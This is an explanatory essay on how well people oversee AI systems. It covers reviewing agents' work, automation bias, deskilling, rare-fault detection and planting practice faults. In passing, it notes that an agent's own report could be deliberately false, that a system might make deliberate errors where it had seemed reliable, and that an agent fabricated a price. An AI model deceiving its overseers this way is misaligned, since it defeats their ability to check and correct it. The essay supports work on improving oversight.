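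The researchers suggest that a failure briefly makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to return them to their old habits. They call the evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons not to claim more. Only six people had a correct task in between. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in one about overlapping class times. The difference in timing remained after a statistical adjustment for task difficulty, but that adjustment can't be very precise with 11 cases spread over several tasks.

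The 9.1% is also too low to be explained by the effect of the failure wearing off alone. In that case, these people should have fixed about as many as those who had not yet met a failure in that round, who fixed 38.9%. Perhaps they were weaker programmers, or tired, since their silent defect always came last in the round. And the 50% is not far above 38.9% with groups of this size. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a visible failure helps people fix the next silent defect, even for a short time.

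That seems to conflict with the third life-support experiment, in which none of the 22 students who had seen one wrong diagnosis followed another after five correct ones. But both failures in that experiment were of the same kind. In the programming study, the automatic checks caught the visible failure, so participants may have learned that the checks work. To find a silent defect, they needed to learn that code can pass the checks and still be wrong. The results after the first round showed them this, and they did better afterwards. This explanation would fit Bahner and colleagues' finding that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed, but the programming study wasn't designed to test it. A better experiment would randomly give some participants feedback on a silent defect, some a visible failure and some neither.

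### A clearer display doesn't have to mean better judgement

Perhaps overseers miss errors because agents' work is hard to review. An agent searching the web may produce pages of text and dozens of screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make such work easier to review. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent operated a web browser and recorded its steps.

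In the first study, people new to the system gave it several jobs at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of the users noticed this.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the ranking may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's approach looked reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the series of steps, but a sensible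 series can still contain a misread page or an invented price.

For the final study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
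| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgements out of 48, and the detailed results imply that none of it came from catching more errors. They are consistent only with participants catching 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a hit rate of 54%. Participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one, so the false-alarm rate fell slightly.

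Participants became more confident without catching more errors. Their confidence rose most when they had accepted a wrong answer, which is when it could do the most harm. With only 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise. The interval for the improvement in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence after a missed error only just excludes it. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays.

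None of the three studies measured the effect of practice, but they suggest one way it could mislead people. If a display makes reviewing feel quick and complete, each review that turns up nothing could make users more confident even when they are missing nearly half the errors. Nobody has tested whether this happens over weeks of use.

The new display also depended on the agent's own account. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's record even where it was wrong. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, a green tick appeared beside that requirement. A deliberately false report would have produced the same tick.

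## What do overseers learn from long use, and what do they lose?

Someone who has worked with an agent for months might have learned not to trust its green ticks. They might have noticed, for example, that it makes up a price when it can't find one, and so check every price and skim the rest. This is the strongest argument that familiarity helps. Nobody can check everything, but an overseer who knows where a system tends to fail can look there. The same amount of checking then turns up more errors, without the overseer having to become more suspicious in general. In signal detection theory, this is a rise in sensitivity.

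### Learning where a system fails

A mental model is a user's picture of what a system can and can't do. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) used a game to study how people form one. Players sorted boxes into defective and sound with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could also press a button that always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting all of Marvin's answers would therefore earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), the same as always pressing the button.

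To make money, players had to learn where Marvin went wrong. Its errors followed a rule, such as "Marvin is wrong on every blue square", and players saw the result after each box. They couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, because the game assigned the true answers at random. Any improvement therefore came from knowing Marvin better. Players learned a rule more easily when it involved fewer features and when Marvin's errors followed it every time.

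These conditions were favourable for learning because the errors formed a visible pattern, the outcome appeared at once, and Marvin stayed the same for the first half of the game. A radiologist might learn that a program misreads scans from one old machine, but only if someone reports back on the patients. A lawyer whose chatbot occasionally invents cases, on no particular topic, has no pattern to learn. And a mental model built from accidental errors could mislead an overseer if the system made deliberate ones where it had always been reliable.

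### When the system changes

After 75 of the 150 boxes, Bansal and colleagues raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. Marvin now failed on small blue squares instead of all blue squares, and these players did better than people whose Marvin never changed. For others, the update introduced errors on boxes Marvin used to get right, and these players did worse than people who kept the less accurate version because they had to learn a new rule.

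The payments help explain why. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents a box before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 boxes, that improvement was worth 15 cents, so accepting a single wrong answer would wipe it out. If errors had cost less, even the disruptive update might have increased players' earnings.

A developer who looks only at overall accuracy won't see this problem. Bansal and colleagues therefore defined a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained ordinary prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved performance, but one model that predicted deaths in hospital had a compatibility score of only 40%. Few real updates involve such a large jump in training data. They also found that penalising new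 errors during training could make an update more compatible, with little loss of accuracy at first.

Chatbot users face the same difficulty whenever a provider replaces the model. What they learned about the old model may leave them worse off than knowing nothing, because they still use it to decide which answers don't need checking.

### Teaching the pattern

Training might teach users a system's weaknesses, so that they don't have to discover them for themselves. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to find groups of cases where people trusted an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. In a short course, participants judged an example from a group, found out whether they and the AI were right, and then read a rule about when to use the AI's answer.

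In the main task, people judged whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. The AI was right 79.0% of the time, and people working alone were right 78.5% of the time. People who used the AI without taking the course scored 77.2%, and those who had taken the course scored 82.6%. A simpler course had examples and feedback but no rules, and it used a different method to choose the groups. Its participants scored 80.4%, which was not significantly better than the people who took no course.

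This gain in overall accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people caught more errors. People who took the course chose the AI's answer more often (25.5% of the time, up from 16.5%), so part of the gain may have come from accepting more good advice. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) has more direct evidence on catching errors. In experiments with 225 people and three tasks, telling participants how a model performed on particular kinds of cases could help them correct its failures and rely on it where it was more accurate than they were.

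Mozannar and colleagues' course had no effect on a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5. The researchers note that the model's explanations often showed when it was uncertain, so people may not have needed the course. Participants were also right only 52.8% of the time without help, so learning that the AI was weak on a topic would have been of limited use to those who knew even less about it.

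People can also learn the wrong pattern. In an earlier experiment that Mozannar and colleagues describe, participants wrote down where they thought an AI did well or badly, and only half described those cases correctly. Those who did later performed better than the rest.

### Recognising AI writing is a different skill

The most impressive figures on familiarity come from the related task of detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read articles and decide whether a human or an AI had written each one. Half of the articles were AI-written, and each of these had a human-written counterpart with the same title.

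Four people who had never used LLMs, or had never used them for writing, flagged 56.7% of the AI articles and 51.7% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing. Five people who often used LLMs for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones. These averages give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. The majority vote of the five frequent users was wrong on one of 300 articles.

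Russell and colleagues gave the frequent users no training or feedback, but these users had probably had plenty of both at work, in a sense. People who ask a chatbot for a draft know that it is AI-written, so every request gives them another labelled example. The mistakes in the drafts aren't labelled in the same way, so someone could read thousands of drafts and learn the style without learning much about the errors.

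To identify AI-written text, the readers in Russell and colleagues' test relied heavily on formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings and words that are common in AI writing, such as "crucial". These features are as common in true paragraphs as in false ones, so a reader could get a perfect score on the test without being able to spot a single factual error. An overseer already knows that the AI wrote the text and needs to know whether details such as dates are right.

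Even this skill depended partly on which model wrote the article. One of the five caught at least 87% of the articles from the earlier models but only 17% of those from o1-Pro, which OpenAI released during the study. That reader caught none once the researchers had o1-Pro make its articles sound more human. Another, who had never used Claude, caught 80% of Claude's articles but also flagged 30% of the human ones in that round. The other readers mostly judged the articles correctly when new models were introduced, so these lapses didn't show in the majority vote. There were only five frequent users, and all of them used LLMs for jobs such as editing or copywriting, so some of their advantage may also have come from skill with prose.

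### Losing skill, or just the habit of looking

Long use could also weaken the skills people need to check a system. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, distinguish this loss of skill from complacency, which should disappear once the automation is gone, while the loss of skill would persist, at least for a while.

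Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers flying with a high level of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next steps and recognising instrument failures. Macnamara and colleagues expected AI to cause greater losses of skill because it takes over more of the thinking, but in 2024 they knew of no research that had tested this for AI assistants.

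*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provided some evidence a year later. Late in 2021, four Polish clinics began to use an AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The AI was on only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. The researchers compared these examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

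Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The researchers didn't randomise the before-and-after comparison. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or other differences between patients could still explain it. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed in either period, so the detection rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas they found. The average number of advanced adenomas found hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after), but these were too rare for a firm conclusion.

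If the AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have got used to a screen that showed them where to look, and searched less actively when it didn't. I doubt that they had forgotten what an adenoma looks like, because three months is a short time to lose a skill that most had practised for decades and were still using on days without AI.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjustment for differences between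 patients, there was no sign of a lasting gain or loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that unaided detection may suffer while doctors are still using AI for other patients, then recover after they stop. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.) For experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI had gone were 0.93 times the earlier odds (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure for adenomas was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). Both results are compatible with a modest loss, so they conflict less than they seem to. The AI also hadn't helped the experienced Norwegians find more polyps, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

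Neither study measured how often doctors spotted growths that the AI had missed. That would test oversight directly, because the AI draws no box around a growth it misses, so the doctor has to find it unaided.

### Judging news after help from a chatbot

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, a 2025 MIT Media Lab study by Rani, Danry and colleagues, 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

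This decline is the difference between the tests that followed the first and last chats, although MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy on the items participants judged at the start of each session, before they had any help, fell by 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant (interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness after using the chatbot explains at least part of the larger decline.

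No comparison group did the same sessions without a chatbot, so participants may have got bored, or the later items may have been harder. Of the 105 people who started, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items and stayed about the same on real ones. If participants had only become more reluctant to call items fake, their accuracy on real items should have risen. Instead, they seem to have become less able to tell the two apart, at least at the end of a session. Roughly a quarter of participants thought they were improving.

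In the team's earlier experiment, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), 80 people's accuracy rose from about 60% to 90% with a chatbot. On new items without it, their accuracy returned to 60%, no better or worse than before.

These studies provide little evidence about catching a chatbot's own mistakes. Before the month-long study, Rani and colleagues removed six of the 55 news items because their system had misjudged them, so participants had little chance to practise disagreeing with it when it was wrong.

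### Learning to program with AI

Beginners, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn a Python library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers knew Python but had never used this library, which helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

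According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Using AI didn't save a significant amount of time. The score gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

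The researchers watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
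| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The people who had the assistant check their code did worst. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors but solved them alone, and scored about as well as the group without AI. The groups were tiny, though. People also chose their own approach, so more motivated or more skilled programmers may have asked better questions.

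The writer Tom Smykowski argued, in a reply quoted by InfoQ (2026), that the experiment shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That seems right. The experiment also tested participants' knowledge immediately after a session in which they had been told to work as fast as possible, so it can't show what happens over months on the job.

Other experiments have found conflicting average effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI during study raised students' later test scores, and some of the gain remained after a week. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports the initial gain as 0.27 standard deviations. But it also describes trials with 1,222 people in which AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

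Differences in how people used the AI may explain why these results differ. In the trials that found a loss, the loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the experiment that found a gain, students who asked for explanations benefited most, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their advantage when they no longer had the AI. As with Shen and Tamkin's programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so these habits may not have caused the difference.

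Work done with AI can hide a lack of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. Those who asked may have been weaker solvers to begin with, but their results with AI still overstated what they could do alone. Yao (2026) similarly argues in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that two programmers can produce the same work with AI and have learned very different amounts. An employer who wants to know whether someone can still check the AI's work would have to test them without it.

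### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

In the studies discussed earlier, Python skill was associated with finding silent defects, but experience with agents wasn't. Clinical experience gave mammogram readers some protection against wrong advice.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of the subject on a much larger scale, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, so a senior engineer could count as a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language, and an accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert on an accounting script.

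Sessions by novices ended in "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. A coding background mattered less: people in software jobs succeeded in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%. The comparison by expertise controlled for the type and estimated value of the task, among other things.

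However, the report measures whether Claude judged that users had achieved their goals, not whether they caught errors. Verified success also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved changes to the code. A novice who accepted a defect that the tests missed could therefore count as successful, while an expert who spotted it and abandoned the work could count as a failure. Claude also rated users' expertise partly on whether they corrected it and what they asked it to verify, so the ratings already include some of the oversight that expertise is supposed to improve.

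Even so, knowledge of the subject, unlike knowledge of the tool, still applies when a new model replaces the old one. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who tells Claude which rules a script must follow and notices when the script gets an unusual month-end case wrong. But accountants usually learn those rules by doing the accounts, and a trainee who has always left that work to an agent may not know that the month-end figure is wrong.

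## Why are rare faults missed, and can short bursts of practice correct this?

Even an accountant who knows what a wrong month-end figure looks like may overlook one when nearly all the figures are right. This is the prevalence effect, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated in 2005 with displays somewhat like airport security X-rays. People missed about 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

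Nobody in that experiment had an automated aid to rely on, so an overseer could miss rare faults without any automation bias, simply because most of what they check is sound.

A more reliable system would still result in fewer missed faults overall. At these rates, an observer shown a thousand displays would miss 35 targets if half the displays had one, but only three if one in a hundred did. However, an overseer who misses one fault in 14 on a test where faults are common may miss nearly one in three at work, where they are rare.

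Professionals also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since a research session also differs from a working day in pressure and interruptions.

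### A stricter standard and a shorter search

Researchers usually explain the effect with two thresholds: how much evidence people need before reporting a target (the criterion), and how long they search before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

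There is strong evidence that when targets are rare, people change their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that the criterion was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because the biggest effects came from the smaller studies and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, but the estimate is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

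Haste alone can't explain why people miss rare targets. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert also tested people on simulated luggage in which 98% of bags contained a target. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010), people raised more false alarms but didn't give their very frequent "target present" answers any faster.

For someone who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible, a stricter criterion is sensible when faults are rare. Suppose a share p of the items is faulty and a missed fault costs k times as much as a false alarm. In the standard signal detection model, the criterion with the lowest total cost is

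c = ln[(1 − p) / (kp)] / d′

The reviewer in the first section caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 20% of sound items, which gives a d′ of 1.68. If one item in ten is faulty, and missing a fault is as bad as flagging a sound item, the best c is about 1.31. The reviewer would then make about 82 mistakes per thousand items instead of 200, but would catch only 32% of the faults. If one item in a hundred is faulty, the best c is about 2.73, and the reviewer would catch about 3% of the faults.

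Keeping the original neutral criterion makes sense only if a missed fault does nine times as much harm as a false alarm in the first case, and 99 times as much in the second. Many missed faults are that harmful. A false alarm about an agent's command might waste a minute, while a missed fault could let the agent delete a company's database. The mammography study suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even when the stakes are high.

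### Slips of the finger

Some of the misses in laboratory experiments may have been slips. In Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), 20 young adults looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and other objects. Half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Share of displays with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
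|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

People had often recognised the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the prevalence effect comes largely from hasty responses and disappears when people can correct them. But each group had only ten people, so the remaining rise from 4% to 10% could be real even though it wasn't statistically significant.

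Van Wert and colleagues then gave people a correction key in a search of more realistic luggage images, and the prevalence effect persisted. This is compatible with the earlier result, because responses in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds on average, so people could easily press a key before they had taken in what they saw. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so such slips are unlikely to account for many of their misses.

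A programmer clicking quickly through permission prompts could easily approve a command by mistake. If the agent waited a few seconds before running each command, the programmer might notice some of these slips and withdraw the approval. The delay wouldn't help a programmer who had read the command and thought it was harmless.

### Attempts at a cure

Slowing people down did not help much. When Wolfe and colleagues penalised overly quick answers, people took longer but still missed many rare targets. They may have decided just as early and then waited.

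Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other remedies that failed. Showing people which parts of a display they hadn't looked at did not make their searches more thorough. Recording them on video improved detection in general but left the prevalence effect as large as before. The effect did disappear when people were told to pick the item that looked most like a target, instead of deciding whether a target was present. But this means picking something in every display, and the effect came back when other researchers asked people to then decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An overseer asked to point out the weakest step in an AI's reasoning would likewise still have to decide whether that step was wrong.

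More reviewers may not help either, because they tend to err in the same direction and a majority vote amplifies the errors most of them make. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students missed even more.

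Wolfe's laboratory had more success with short bursts of frequent targets. *Curing the Prevalence Effect in Visual Search* (2010) reports two experiments with simulated luggage. In the first, bursts alone failed. People were more willing to report a weapon while guns and knives were common, but became less willing again as soon as these weapons became rare.

In the second, people got full feedback during bursts of 40 images with frequent targets, and no feedback while targets were rare. They missed 21% of the rare targets, compared with 45% for people searching similar images without the bursts. The miss rate when targets were common was 18%, so the bursts removed nearly all of the prevalence effect.

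*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of practice with feedback increased the detection of rare targets, and they also increased false alarms. A looser criterion for reporting a target would produce both changes. More false alarms at an airport mean more bags to search by hand, and an overseer of AI would spend more time investigating sound work.

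### When feedback does harm

When faults are rare, withholding feedback helps because feedback would naturally lead the reviewer to object less. If one item in ten is faulty, the reviewer with the neutral criterion raises nine false alarms for every missed fault, so nine out of ten corrections would be for objecting too much. If half the items were faulty, the two kinds of mistake would be equally common, and feedback would not push the reviewer either way.

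*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people judged whether dots, ranging in colour from purple to blue, were blue. Each condition had 51 people, and the share of dots from the blue half of the range dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People who received feedback became less willing to call an ambiguous dot blue, while those without feedback became more willing. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they keep saying no and try to compensate.

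People who did the condition with feedback first also stayed strict when the feedback stopped. After a burst with frequent targets, the same kind of carry-over seems to work in the opposite direction, with people keeping the looser criterion because they get no feedback showing that it no longer suits the task.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards caution. The estimated difference was about one standard deviation, but the interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86) and the studies also differed in other ways.

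Feedback still made sense in the earlier programming experiment, because one task in three had a silent defect and participants could learn from the results that they were missing some. With a system that errs once in a thousand outputs, the same feedback would mostly confirm that the outputs were fine.

Withholding feedback has its own risk. In *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), 226 people classified 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth, with no feedback. The task simulated cases that an AI passes to a human because it is unsure. People classified 62% of smooth galaxies correctly when nine in ten were smooth, 72% when half were, and 79% when one in ten was. They did worse on the common kind, perhaps because a long run of the same answer made them doubt themselves. They had also seen six examples of each kind beforehand, which may have led them to expect an even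 mix. An overseer with similar expectations might flag too many sound items instead of missing faults.

Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a commercial platform label images of blood cells, and varied how many of the images with feedback showed cancerous cells. People got feedback after a third of the images and couldn't tell beforehand which ones. In every condition, 20% of the images without feedback showed cancerous cells. When the share was also 20% among the images with feedback, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and raised false alarms on about 10–15% of the healthy ones. When half the images with feedback showed cancerous cells, misses fell and false alarms rose, so the two error rates became much more even.

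However, prizes depended only on performance on the images with feedback. This gave people who saw the balanced mix a financial reason to say "cancerous" more often, and the experiment can't separate the effect of this incentive from that of the feedback.

### People get better at finding what they practised on

Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment in 2026 with a simpler task, in which 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A burst of 50 displays with feedback, half of which contained a T, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the rest of the task. Scattering 50 displays that contained a T through the task, each followed by feedback, worked about as well.

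The next experiment had two targets, a T and an O. When every planted target was a T, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. When both letters were planted, detection of each letter improved more the larger its share of the planted targets.

Eye tracking suggested why. In a version where four-fifths of the planted targets were the same letter, students found 75.6% of real targets, up from 68.0%. They didn't inspect significantly more items in displays without a target, but they looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often. So planting targets could make students pay more attention to one kind of target without making them search more thoroughly overall.

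In the last experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback. This is less surprising given that a planted target without feedback is the same as any other target, so adding them meant the favoured letter was no longer very rare. Each letter had been in 10% of the displays, and planting raised this to 27.5% for the favoured letter and 12.5% for the other. Students found 78.9% of the favoured letter, up from 70.5%, while the gain for the other was small and not significant. Students with feedback did better overall, but planting did not help them significantly more than it helped students without feedback.

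False alarms were so rare in these experiments that Becker and colleagues couldn't calculate sensitivity or criterion. They think better-directed searching may have raised sensitivity. Wolfe's luggage experiments, which used harder images, suggested a change of criterion instead.

Practice can be even narrower than this. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, 16 volunteers who trained on X-ray images got better at spotting knives, but the improvement did not carry over to knives of other sizes. And in a luggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise.)

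Bahner and colleagues' students learned similarly narrow lessons from practice. Trainers might avoid this by teaching people what items without faults look like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item and could then search simulated bags effectively for things that didn't belong. This approach could suit overseers who can't list every possible fault, though it may be less useful for faults that look much like correct work, such as a wrong number in a report.

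### Airport screeners and security cameras

Wolfe and colleagues tested the burst method on newly trained US airport screeners in a study published in 2013. The screeners searched five sets of X-rayed bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth, where they were common and the screeners got feedback. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the screeners were better at finding threats in the fourth set and that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

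This is encouraging because the screeners had been trained for the job. But every screener had the burst in the fourth set, so they might have done better in the fifth simply because they had already searched four. Even if the burst caused the improvement, we can't tell whether the frequent threats, the feedback or both were responsible. Caruso and colleagues describe the result as a looser criterion that persisted after the burst, so the screeners probably also became more willing to stop harmless bags.

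FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes Judith Gelernter's surveillance experiment at Carnegie Mellon University, in which 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched simulated security-camera footage for two hours. Most of their attention went to counting and classifying hats, but they also had to click when they saw a threat. Researchers randomly assigned them footage containing two, nine or 25 threats. People shown two threats missed about 45% of them, and people shown 25 missed about 25%, although most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

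Gelernter recommends showing guards simulated threats regularly. The experiment supports that only indirectly, because the threats stayed frequent for the whole two hours, so it didn't test whether people who had seen many threats would stay alert once threats became rare. The estimate for the group with two threats is also rough, since its 36 members had only 72 chances between them to catch one.

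### From luggage to code

All of these burst experiments measured the benefit within a single session. The students in Becker and colleagues' experiment saw 125 ordinary displays after the burst, which would have taken about seven minutes. The airport screeners' improvement lasted into the next set of bags. An overseer might need the benefit to last for weeks, during which they would keep learning from ordinary work how rare faults are.

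Checking an AI's work also differs from searching a picture. A screener knows roughly what a gun looks like, and if there is one, it is somewhere in the image. A fault in a chain of reasoning may be an assumption that the AI never stated, so a checker can't find it by searching the text. The programmers who missed silent defects mostly hadn't overlooked something visible. A looser criterion might have made them more suspicious, but they would still have needed to think of testing a refund.

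The prevalence effect most closely matches tasks where the fault is obvious to anyone who looks, such as spotting the dangerous command in Anthropic's experiment. Testers there caught fewer of these commands after a long run of harmless prompts, which is consistent with the effect. A burst of obviously dangerous prompts might restore their attention for a while.

Expectations about likely faults seem to guide code reviewers, much as the planted letters guided Becker and colleagues' students. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, 12 of the participants (37.5%) changed what they looked for when the code was labelled as LLM-written. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect fewer logical errors and more quality or consistency problems. Practice on planted logical errors might correct that expectation, but it could also draw attention away from other faults, such as a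 missing security check.

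## Do faults planted in live work keep reviewers alert?

If the benefit of a practice session wears off, an employer could keep planting faults in the work itself. In 1964, the psychologist Donald Broadbent remarked that people had often suggested a similar approach to help radar operators and industrial inspectors, which was to mix artificial signals with real ones.

Psychologists tested this in experiments on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (Reece, 1973) reviewed the early work and found that adding artificial signals generally improved detection. In an experiment by Wilkinson, people listened for an hour and tried to tell half-second tones from slightly shorter ones. Some sessions included 40 extra signals identical to the real ones, with full, partial or no feedback. The extra signals improved detection,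 and people did better with feedback than without it. They also raised more false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from being more willing to report a signal.

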